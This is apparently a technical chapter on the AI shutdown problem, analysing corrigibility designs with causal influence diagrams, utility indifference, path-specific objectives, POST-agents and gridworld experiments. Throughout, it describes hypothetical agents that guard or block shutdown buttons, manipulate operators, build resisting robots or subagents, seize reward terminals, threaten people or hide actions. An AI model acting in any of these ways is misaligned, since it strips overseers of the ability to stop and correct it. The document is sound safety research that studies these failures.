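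## What causal diagrams prove about an agent's incentives

So far, we have tested each design with examples such as the coin and the arm. An example can reveal a fault but can't rule out others. A causal diagram can sometimes show that an agent has no reason to influence its button, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method.

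### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is the diagram of a causal model with two special kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities whose expected sum it maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which becomes its equation. The model then supports interventions and counterfactuals like any other causal model.

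In one example, a program recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions. The designers want the program to match posts to the user's interests, but they don't want it to make clicks easier to predict by polarising the user.

To separate these motives, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual. They work out what value a variable X would have had if the agent had taken some other action d, then give X that value while everything else still responds to the agent's actual action. Write U(X_d) for the utility in this mixed case. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

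E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some action d, where both expectations use what the agent knows when it chooses. In the example, the program has an instrumental control incentive on opinions if it would get a different number of clicks by showing the same posts to a user whose opinions other posts had shaped.

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision to X and on to a utility node. No choice of equations can produce the incentive without such a path, but the path guarantees only that at least one choice does.

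A control incentive requires both halves of the path. An agent might benefit from good weather, but it has no control incentive on the weather if it can't affect the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced this restriction because an earlier definition included events the agent could not bring about. The definition also excludes side effects. If the program's utility came from clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original opinions, it would have no incentive to change those opinions, but its posts might still change them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that a formal definition of intention has the same graphical criteria as control incentives, which fits this distinction between what an agent aims at and what it merely causes.

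Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy makes the agent's decision depend on a variable. The designer of a shutdown button wants the agent to have a response incentive but no control incentive on the button.

### The button before and after compensation

In the shutdown problem, the first action a_1 can influence Press, and Press influences utility. The definition covers only one decision, so we assume that the agent's later choice of a_2 follows a known rule. The path a_1 → Press → U then allows a control incentive.

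Under the plain mixture of U_N and U_S, the agent does have this incentive. In the earlier example with shutdown worth 0, its best choice is to give up 1 of the 10 its work is worth. This lowers the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, so it expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If it gave up the 1 but the button behaved as though it hadn't, it would expect only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5.

Adding the compensation term does not remove the path, because the utility formula still depends on whether somebody presses the button. The incentive disappears in this example only because the numbers cancel. If the agent leaves the button alone, its utility is now 10 whether or not somebody presses it, so a change in the button's behaviour makes no difference. The graphical test can't detect a cancellation like this.

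Carey and Everitt (2023) state in *Human Control* that indifference methods remove the control incentive. They represent the agent's objective with a second diagram, in which the button is fixed in the unpressed position and no arrow runs from a_1 to the button. That diagram represents do(not Press), but the compensation term conditions on no press. Intervening and conditioning match only if, whatever the agent does, the press is independent of everything else that affects utility.

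The example of the coin and the arm doesn't meet this condition. Suppose again that the programmers press the button with probability 0.2 however the coin lands, and that shutdown is worth 0. Building the arm is worth 10. Now suppose the agent builds the arm but the button behaves as though it had only watched. The button stays up with probability 0.8, in which case U_N averages 5. With probability 0.2 the programmers press it, and the agent receives the compensation of 10 for building the arm. The total is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

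| Case | Value of the best action | Value if the button behaved as under the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Compensation, press independent of luck | 10 | 10 |
| Compensation, coin and arm | 10 | 6 |

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the agent with the compensation term therefore still has a control incentive on the button. Neither paper works through this case.

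Each successful repair cuts the path at a different place. Applying do(not Press) to the whole objective removes the arrow from a_1 into Press. Calculating the bonus from the coin actually seen removes the arrow out of Press, since the agent gets 10 after heads and 0 after tails whether or not anyone presses the button. Applying do(not Press) to the bonus alone removes neither arrow, and the arm kept half of its advantage.

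### Shutdown instructability

An agent with no incentive to control its shutdown button may still be dangerous. Carey and Everitt therefore define safe shutdown by what happens rather than by what the agent is trying to do. In their model, the agent acts, the human may press the button, the agent acts again, and the human receives utility V, where 0 is neutral. The event Off means the agent and any subagents have shut down. Off is separate from the agent's second action because an agent that has already built disobedient subagents may be unable to shut everything down.

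They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. It is obedient if P(Off | do(Press)) = 1. It ensures vigilance if the human always presses the button when, given what they know, they expect to be better off with the agent shut down. It is cautious if shutting down would leave V with an expected value of at least 0. Without the last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

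The intervention in the first condition matters because an agent might ensure that nobody ever presses the button. It would then never disobey an actual press, even if it would have ignored the button if someone had pressed it. Carey and Everitt call an agent "weakly" instructable if it obeys only the presses that can occur under its policy.

A shutdown instructable agent provably gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever the human would expect to do better with the agent off, vigilance ensures that the human presses the shutdown button, and obedience ensures that the agent shuts down. In all other cases, letting the agent continue is expected to be at least as good as shutting it down. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as one that always shuts down, which caution ensures would give the human an expected utility of at least 0.

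Obedience and vigilance also protect people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down exactly when the user would want it to. If the user's values changed and they just wanted the chatbot to obey, its expected value to them would fall to −1, which is worse than shutting it down. Agents that are obedient and ensure vigilance, and only those agents, never leave the human worse off than shutdown would under any change in the human's values and behaviour that keeps them vigilant.

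### What indifference leaves out

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weakly instructable agent if U_S is a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, but their proof needs strong assumptions. Every first action that maximises expected U_N given no press must leave the human vigilant and the agent able to obey, which is most of what a designer would have hoped to prove. A press and no press must also both be possible under every policy, and every policy must be cautious.

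The diagram explains why the ability to obey can't be taken for granted in the earlier machinery example. A wire that carries the shutdown signal is not on any path from the agent's action to the utility it is maximising. The agent has no incentive to cut or maintain the wire, so it will let the wire decay if maintenance would reduce that utility even slightly.

The same reasoning applies to the human's information. Suppose the agent learns that its machinery is about to injure someone, and that the operators would press the button if they knew. If the warning can affect the agent's utility only through the press, cutting the path at the button makes the agent indifferent to whether the operators know about the danger. This removes its incentive to report the danger as well as its incentive to hide it.

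The causal version with weight on both functions, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to maintain the wire, just as it gave the agent a reason to keep the machinery obedient. Their theorem for this version assumes that some obedient policy exists, but not that every tempting first action leaves the agent able to obey. It also assumes that the resulting policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. Under these assumptions, the agent is fully obedient, not just weakly obedient.

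Carey and Everitt give a case in which vigilance fails under both versions. The human is equally likely to want the agent on or off, and asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation earns the agent a small extra reward whether or not the button is pressed, and as a side effect the human sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they want it. Each such failure reduces the human's utility by 4. Both versions manipulate the human for the extra reward, which gives the human an expected utility of −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

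Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises a reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. It is sound almost by definition, but whether the human is vigilant depends on the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it instead. They hope that approximations will be enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising effects that are hard to reverse.

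### Removing an effect along chosen paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea of cutting a path. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's political beliefs are an example, and one could treat a shutdown button the same way. The agent maximises the effect of its action on utility along every path except those through the delicate variable Z.

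To remove the agent's incentive to control a variable Z, the designer chooses a default action ā. The agent then scores an action a by the utility that would result if it took a but Z had the value it would have had under ā. This objective is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines a control incentive. The agent can't raise its score by changing Z, so it no longer has an incentive to control it.

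In the simplest test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent that scores its actions as if the person always stayed on the path expects no reward from the short route, so it takes the long one. This agent still observes whether the path is actually clear. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route.

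Using the default action also prevents one of the bad bets that do(not Press) produces, the ticket that pays 10 if people try to press the button and it stays up. If doing nothing is the default, the agent supposes that the button goes down exactly when people would have pressed it on an idle agent. Buying the ticket doesn't affect whether they try, so the agent values it at 0 instead of 5. The agent again expects some attempts to fail when it considers an action that would provoke people into trying, because it then expects more attempts without expecting more presses. The default also has the drawback that Taylor found in stratified indifference, since people rarely need to shut down an idle machine.

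Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if Z is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Agents with path-specific objectives changed users' preferences more slowly than ordinary agents did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. The results support the claim about incentives, but they also show that it guarantees little in an unstable system.

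Experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step, because the same variable would have to respond to the agent's action along one path and to the default action along another. A simulator can do this, but in the real world the designer needs further assumptions.

### Planning in an altered model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the alteration explicit in the agent's design. The agent learns to predict the real world and uses its predictions to build a "planning world" that differs from the real one by design. It works out the best action in the planning world and takes that action in the real world.

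Holtman designs a stop button by leaving its effect out of the planning world, where people can press the button but the agent keeps working. In the real world, a separate rule makes the agent stop when somebody presses it. The planning agent has no direct incentive to guard the button, and because its plans determine what the real agent does, the real agent has none either.

This cuts the arrow leading out of the button instead of the arrow leading into it. The agent therefore knows that the button goes down when people press it, and it would pay nothing for the earlier ticket. But it would overpay for a ticket that paid 10 if somebody pressed the button and the agent kept working.

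His second design has an input terminal through which people can send the agent a new reward function. An ordinary planner would take over the terminal. If it could either make 10 paperclips or enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000, it would enter the function. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman reroutes the arrows in the planning world so that the present reward function determines all future rewards. The agent therefore plans as if later signals will not change its reward function, though in the real world it adopts each new function when it arrives. Holtman says this agent behaves exactly like one he built earlier with a balancing term in the reward, in the style of Armstrong's indifference, but that the diagram makes its safety properties easier to see.

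He claims only that the agent lacks a *direct* incentive. The agent might still melt the terminal down for paperclips, so he suggests putting it far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. An agent might also plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and block access to the stop button first because that makes the threats work better. In simulations from his earlier work, people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work, much like the people with bombs in Taylor's example.

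### What the proofs assume

The threats show that the test's result depends on which variables the designer includes in the diagram. The button has no path to utility because its effect is missing from the planning world. But people's willingness to help does have a path to utility, and the agent can control people by controlling the button. A diagram that left out their willingness to help would pass the test even though the agent still had an incentive to control the button.

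Every theorem here also requires the arrows to be correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers already know some of the arrows, because they built the agent and chose its objective. Farquhar and colleagues are less hopeful about arrows in the outside world, where it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables. Even a correct diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a diagram.

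The definition of a control incentive refers to optimal policies. A trained agent is rarely optimal, and it may have learned, in situations that the diagram doesn't represent, to protect its button. The proofs apply to the objective and don't show whether an agent has learned to pursue it.

### Whether capable agents contain causal models

A designer who lacks a causal model can sometimes recover one from the agent's decisions, as Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their result applies to an agent that continues to make good decisions after a wide range of interventions on its environment. The designer can work out the probabilities in the underlying causal model by mixing two interventions in different proportions and finding the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, optimal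 decisions are enough to determine the whole model of the variables that affect utility. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model are correspondingly small.

However, their proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program classifies images. It therefore doesn't cover the shutdown problem, which arises because the agent can affect the button.

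Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent to affect its environment. They offer it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices reveal the probability P of each transition from one state to the next, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible, as a fraction. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 101 sub-goals gives an error of at most 0.07. If it succeeds only half as often as possible, the limit rises to 0.1. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its action need not contain such a model.

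This result also doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned much about rare events such as someone pressing a shutdown button. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the same perfect agent could have an error of 0.0045, over four times the true value. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the entire state of the environment, but people's intentions to press the button are usually hidden.

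Work from 2026 examines what agents can learn about causal structure in practice. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) connects causal world models to results on which parts of such a model can be determined from data and which can only be narrowed to a set of equivalent alternatives. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares language-model agents that infer causal dependencies from the results of interventions with agents that are given the true dependencies. This comparison separates the usefulness of causal structure from the effect of errors in discovering it.

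*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) rates causal models for counterfactual reasoning as "largely absent" in current language-model agents. This is consistent with the theorems, which apply only to agents that perform well across a wide range of interventions or goals. An agent that doesn't may have no causal model for a designer to extract, in which case the designer would have to supply the diagram.

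## Later shutdown designs and the probabilities they use

Under do(not Press), the agent planned for a situation in which people push the button but it stays up, so it bought worthless tickets and prepared for bombs. *Stop button*, a post subtitled "towards a causal solution", moves the intervention one step back, to whether people *try* to press the button, and lets the button respond normally.

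### Intervening on what people want

In the notation used so far, the agent gives an action a the score

E[U_S | do(Try); a] + E[U_N | do(not Try); a]

Here, U_S is 1 if the button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, and 0 otherwise. U_N is the goal the designers originally wanted the agent to pursue. To calculate the score, the agent runs its model of the world forward twice, once with people who want to press the button and once with people who don't. Both runs always count equally, so the agent behaves as if there were always a 50% chance that it should stop.

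The agent has no reason to guard the button, because guarding it would lower the first term and wouldn't raise the second, where nobody tries to press it. If the agent pressed the button, it would lower the second term without raising the first, since people who try to press the button succeed anyway. It also gains nothing by frightening or flattering people, because the calculation holds what they want fixed.

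The change also removes both of Taylor's problems. Under do(not Try), the ticket that pays 10 if people try and the button stays up is worth nothing, because nobody tries. People have no use for bombs, since the button works whenever they want it to. The mechanical arm has no benefit, because it only ends runs in which the coin has already come up tails.

But this intervention also cuts an arrow, from the agent's behaviour to people's wishes. A critic in the discussion pointed out that anyone could take the agent's money by betting on whether people will want to shut it down once it starts to act frighteningly. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if the agent does something alarming and nobody then tries to press the button. Under do(not Try), the agent is certain that it will collect, so it will pay almost 10 for a nearly worthless ticket. For the same reason, the threat of shutdown never discourages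 it from doing things people dislike.

The post acknowledges several other problems. Suppose people who want to press the button succeed 99% of the time, and otherwise trip on the way. The agent can raise the first term from 0.99 towards 1 by monitoring everyone closely and pressing the button for them as soon as it is sure they want it pressed. It also has a reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't try to press the button, and in the worst case it might keep them alive in terrible conditions. It is also unclear whose attempts should count. If any one person's attempt is enough, the agent needs the consent of all humanity to keep running. If only people nearby count, there may be nobody whose attempt would count.

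The design doesn't solve the subagent problem. If the agent stops when asked but its drones keep going and kill everyone, both terms can still be high. The author later noticed that the agent could more simply arrange to restart after shutting down, which would satisfy U_S and leave it free to pursue U_N.

### Training with altered people

To build such an agent, the post proposes training it in simulations with separate models of physics and people. The designer swaps the model of people so that somebody wants to press the button in some runs and nobody does in others. Training rewards U_S in the first kind of run and U_N in the second.

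The critic asked what the agent would do when people wanted to stop it for an ordinary reason, such as seeing it build something that will kill them all. Their wish has an ordinary cause, so if only a wish imposed from outside activates U_S, the agent can lock the doors to the button and carry on.

The author replied that the agent could not tell the difference. In training, the simulation can run normally at first, letting the agent behave in alarming ways, and override people's wishes only partway through. The imposed wish to press the button would then sometimes follow behaviour that could explain it, and an agent that had locked the doors would score badly in those runs.

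The critic's objection about leaving the simulation is harder to answer. People's wishes never depend on the agent's actions in training, but they do in the real world, so good behaviour in training may not carry over. The critic argued that a capable agent would work out that ordinary physics governs its simulated world, apart from a strange force acting on human brains. Once deployed, it would see people's wishes change right after its actions and conclude that it could control which utility function applied. It would then have a reason to manipulate people whenever it could get more utility under one function than the other.

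The author doubted that neural networks would generalise this way, since every training run would contradict the idea that the agent influences people's wishes. An agent that shuts down promptly would also spend little time in the unfamiliar situation. But the author admitted underestimating the objection, and neither side had experimental evidence. The formula specifies what the agent should do when its actions can't affect people's wishes, but not what a trained agent will do when they can.

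The critic also considered whether the design would work if the agent really held the required beliefs. In one version, the agent believes that a coin tossed at the start determines whether people can ever want to press the button, and that later coins determine when they do. The agent wants to learn the result of the first coin quickly. According to the critic, this could again give it a reason to manipulate people, now to gather information. It might, for example, pick somebody up and scare them so that any wish to press the button would show immediately.

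In a revised version, the agent believes that its actions cannot affect how people's desire to shut it down changes over time. U_S applies if this desire ever passes a threshold, and U_N applies otherwise. The critic found no quick way to break this version and called it progress, although the agent still has to act on a false assumption. The critic later judged it essentially equivalent to a simpler design, in which a hidden fact determines whether the agent should shut down. The agent treats this fact as independent of its actions, but a press of the button convinces it that the fact is true. This simpler design is close to the earlier scheme, in which a hidden device could jam or press the button.

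### Two subagents that have to agree

Wentworth and Lorell's proposal again intervenes on the button, but it divides the agent into two subagents. One pursues U_N and plans under do(not Press), while the other pursues U_S and plans under do(Press). They bargain over what the whole agent does, so the designer doesn't have to choose fixed weights for the two functions. Each subagent plans as if nothing in the world could affect the button, so neither has an incentive to influence it.

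A commenter objected that the two subagents could still agree to manipulate the button. Suppose someone has entered the agent in a lottery for paperclips, and winning would also make the agent harder to shut down. The commenter considered three equally likely scenarios. In A, people press the button, and in B they don't. Both subagents get 0 in A and B. In C, the agent gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second. The only decision is whether to press the button in C.

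| Plan for scenario C | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Press, conditioning on the button | 0 | −3 |
| Don't press, conditioning on the button | 3 | 0 |
| Either plan, intervening on the button | 2 | −2 |

If the agent presses the button in C, the first subagent averages over B alone and gets 0, while the second averages over A and C and gets (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If the agent doesn't press the button in C, the first subagent's average rises to (0 + 6)/2 = 3, and the second's rises to 0. Both subagents therefore prefer not to press it. Moving C from one group to the other improves both averages without improving any scenario, which is the same fault that weak indifference had.

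The reply was that the commenter had conditioned on the button instead of intervening on it, and the commenter agreed. The table's last row, which is not from that discussion, shows the difference. If setting the button changes nothing else, each subagent averages over all three scenarios regardless of the plan for C, so the subagents have nothing to agree on. The objection is valid against a version of the design that conditions on the button, but not against the version Wentworth and Lorell proposed.

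The commenter had other objections that apply to the causal version. One subagent is certain that the button will go down and the other that it will stay up, so the agent as a whole has no coherent probability for a press. Both also plan as if the button might move by itself, and its position matters a lot to both. They would therefore agree to lock it in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could cut its wires or block the view of it. This would prevent people from pressing the button, even though neither subagent intends that.

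Because the first subagent plans under do(not Press), it also has the usual reasons to buy worthless tickets and prepare for bombs. The second subagent can only refuse plans that are bad for U_S.

### Conditioning on the time of shutdown

A different approach starts from the theorems in *The shutdown problem*, where Thornley proves that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the shutdown button to the other, and that more patient agents will give up more in advance to get the state they prefer. But the theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, if the agent has no preference between two options, even a slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer that one.

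Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) calls the central condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

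No single utility function can represent such preferences. Thornley compares the agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. If choosing at random meant equal utility, both kinds of mint would have the same utility as pistachio, and therefore as each other.

An agent in the real world can seldom choose exactly when people will shut it down. Each action leads to a range of possible shutdown times with different probabilities. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. With some further conditions, this leads to a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

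Σ_l w_l E[U | L = l; a]

L is the number of steps before shutdown. The designer sets the fixed weights w_l by training the agent to treat certain gains at different lengths as equally valuable. The formula leaves out P(L = l; a), the probability that action a leads to length l.

For example, an agent can let people shut it down or spend one paperclip to resist. Shutdown will come either early or late, and the table gives the number of paperclips in each case.

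| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | P(late) | True average | POST score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because resisting makes a late shutdown much more likely. The POST-agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. It behaves as if it couldn't affect when shutdown happens, but it doesn't need to believe this.

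The rule is a version of the fixed-weights formula that uses many possible shutdown times instead of a pressed or unpressed button. Because it conditions on the length instead of intervening on it, it avoids the mistakes of do(not Press) but has those of conditioning.

### Bets correlated with shutdown

The POST-agent refuses the ticket that pays 10 if people try to press the button and the agent keeps running. If the button always works, a late shutdown means nobody tried earlier, so the ticket is worth 0 at every length. The agent doesn't prepare for bombs either, since people don't need them at any length.

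However, the agent misjudges bets on the shutdown time. Suppose there is a 0.99 chance of an early shutdown, and a bet pays 2 if shutdown comes late but loses 1 if it comes early. On average, the bet loses 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. If the agent gives early and late shutdown equal weight, it scores the bet at 2 − 1 = 1 and accepts it. The designer could choose weights that match the real probabilities at the start, but the weights stay the same when the agent's actions change those probabilities.

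Thornley gives an example in which this matters. An agent working for a user can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. The probability that people shut it down before then is 0.01 if it earns the money legally and 0.99 if it steals. On average, the legal option brings in $100 and stealing brings in $3. But stealing brings in $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent steals.

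Thornley accepts that these agents will be reckless, but argues that the harm is limited because the agents let people shut them down and retrain them. If retraining reduces the value of stolen money from 2 to 0, the agent works instead. Designers would need to get only the POST condition right before deploying a dangerous agent, and could correct its other preferences later. This argument depends on people noticing the bad behaviour and stopping it before it does irreversible harm.

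A commenter worried that the agent might still hide its actions. For example, if it wants to build a factory and expects people to destroy the drones it sends to clear the site, it might build the drones secretly, because losing them would reduce its utility at a given shutdown time. Thornley replied that secrecy helps only if people would otherwise fight the drones without shutting the agent down. If they would shut it down instead, secrecy changes only the probabilities of different shutdown times, and the agent ignores those probabilities.

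Like an agent with utility indifference, the POST-agent won't give up even 0.01 to repair its button's wire if the repair affects only how likely each shutdown time is. But it has a reason to prepare for shutdown if careless preparation would lower its utility when shutdown comes early. For example, it would make heavy machinery stop safely if damage from the machinery sufficiently lowered its utility for trajectories of that length.

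Thornley acknowledges that a neutral agent might create other agents that resist shutdown, even if it doesn't resist shutdown itself. But the easiest way for it to create another agent is to copy itself, and an exact copy would also be neutral. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for.

### Managing the news about shutdown

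Thornley also acknowledges that POST-agents can manage the news. In an example adapted from Soares and colleagues, an agent has $2 when someone tosses a coin. If the coin lands badly, the agent earns nothing more and shuts down at step 4. If the coin lands well, people will probably shut the agent down at step 3. If they don't, the agent earns another $3 and shuts down at step 4. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown at step 3 if the coin lands well.

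| | Total | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck, shutdown at step 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good luck, shutdown at step 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good luck, shutdown at step 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average given shutdown at step 3 | | 2 | 2 |
| Average given shutdown at step 4 | | 2.5 | 3.33 |

The agent builds the robot because it makes a late shutdown better evidence of good luck, even though it doesn't change the coin's odds. If the length were set by intervention, the average at step 4 would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 with or without the robot. As with the original compensation term, making the agent follow causal decision theory would not help.

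Thornley does not expect this to cause much trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the toss. If it has already seen the coin land well and has no robot, resisting would leave it worse off at every length, so it allows shutdown. Commitments also use resources. If the robot costs $1, the averages fall to 1 and 2.33, which add up to 3.33, less than the 4.5 the agent gets by doing nothing.

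With equal weights, the agent in this example still builds any robot that costs less than about 42 cents. This limit rises in proportion to the prize, so if good luck were worth another $3,000 instead of $3, the agent would pay up to about $417. Costs therefore discourage the agent from making commitments only when it has little to gain from them.

Thornley adds that an agent that does commit itself will choose the way that uses the fewest resources, and this will usually be easy to see. Given a choice between building a hidden robot and building one that takes slightly fewer resources but will almost certainly get the agent shut down at once, the agent builds the second. If the secret option happens to use the fewest resources, the agent will probably commit to shutting itself down after all but the very best news. This gives it nearly all of the available benefit, so it has little reason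 to resist shutdown as well. Such a commitment is fairly safe, but it would leave the user with an agent that usually shuts itself down.

Evidence about the agent itself can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent reasons that if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful, and so able to make many more paperclips. This might raise the late figure for resisting in the earlier table from 2 to 10. The POST score for resisting would then be 10, compared with 4 for allowing shutdown.

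Thornley replies that surviving without resisting would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work. Surviving after a token effort to resist would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a large one, so an agent that resisted would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's illustration, that small effort raises the probability of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

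### The gridworld experiments

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can produce the required pattern of choices. Their agents moved around small grids, collecting coins. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run. The agent can see its own position and which coins and buttons remain.

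They scored each agent on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

Usefulness = Σ_l P(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / (maximum possible E[C | L = l])

where C is the value of the coins, slightly discounted for delay. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths, which measures how unpredictable they are:

Neutrality = −Σ_l P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l)

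An agent that always extends the run and takes the coin worth 3 has a usefulness of 1 but a neutrality of 0. An agent that extends half its runs and takes the best coin in each case scores 1 on both. If it instead takes a coin worth 1 in the short runs, its usefulness falls to about 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

To encourage random choices of length, the researchers reduced the reward for lengths the agent had already chosen often. They grouped the runs into series. In run i of a series, a coin worth c earned the agent

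λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is 0.9. For example, if both of the first two runs were short, the multiplier in the third is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate. The researchers prove that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of more than one run has the maximum usefulness and the maximum neutrality.

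They trained the agents on nine grids for 2,048 series of 64 runs each, or 131,072 runs in total, using REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They then compared these agents with agents trained on an ordinary reward. The agents trained with the new reward learned to be both useful and neutral. In this setting, they didn't need many more runs than the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively, so making them neutral took little extra training.

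These results extend beyond the simplest agents. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement-learning agents with this kind of reward, and the agents scored close to the maximum on both measures in gridworlds.

The experiments are evidence that designers can train agents to choose at random between known lengths. They don't test whether such agents would also be neutral when the shutdown time is uncertain. That inference depends on Thornley's argument about competent agents. The grids also contain no coin toss that the agent could tie to its shutdown, so they provide no evidence about managing the news.

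### Ranked utilities and shutdown as a message

Nayebi's design, published in proceedings in February 2026, ranks separate utility terms. Under a strict ranking, a lower term matters only when actions tie on all the higher ones. The agent doesn't need compensation for a button press, so it never has to estimate what U_N would have been without one. Combining terms by rank therefore doesn't require choosing between conditioning on the button and intervening on it.

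The choice can still arise within a term. Suppose a designer ranks obedience above U_N, and the agent's machinery can stop safely only half the time. If the obedience term penalises each press the agent fails to obey, the agent can avoid the penalty by preventing all presses, and because obedience ranks higher, it can sacrifice any amount of U_N to do so.

The designer could instead use the probability of shutdown given a press, P(Off | Press; a). But the agent could raise this from 0.5 to 1 with a device that blocks the button whenever the machinery can't stop, because the only remaining presses would be ones it could obey. The device doesn't raise P(Off | do(Press); a), because the intervention presses the button even when the machinery can't stop. This is why Carey and Everitt define obedience with an intervention.

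A strict ranking also makes the agent put even the smallest improvement in obedience above all of its normal work. Unless the designer treats some level of obedience as good enough, the agent could spend all its resources checking its shutdown system, an outcome Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a problem of communication. ("Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another.) The agent's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences. Each option combines an ordinary act with an instruction to shut down or not. The person sends a message containing the instruction and examples of what they would choose from various sets of options. One requirement is that preferences about the ordinary acts don't depend on preferences about shutdown,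 and vice versa, so an attractive task can't become a reason to ignore the instruction.

Conditioning suits this design because the person's wishes cause the message, which makes it evidence of what they want. But an agent that sent the message itself would have to treat it as an intervention, because it would learn nothing from it, just as the program that opened a box at random learned nothing about the prize. Thornley and colleagues raise a different objection to an earlier design of this type, in which the agent treats attempts to press the button as evidence that shutting down would serve its goal. That goal must already be to maximise the user's utility, so the design seems to require a solution to the alignment problem.
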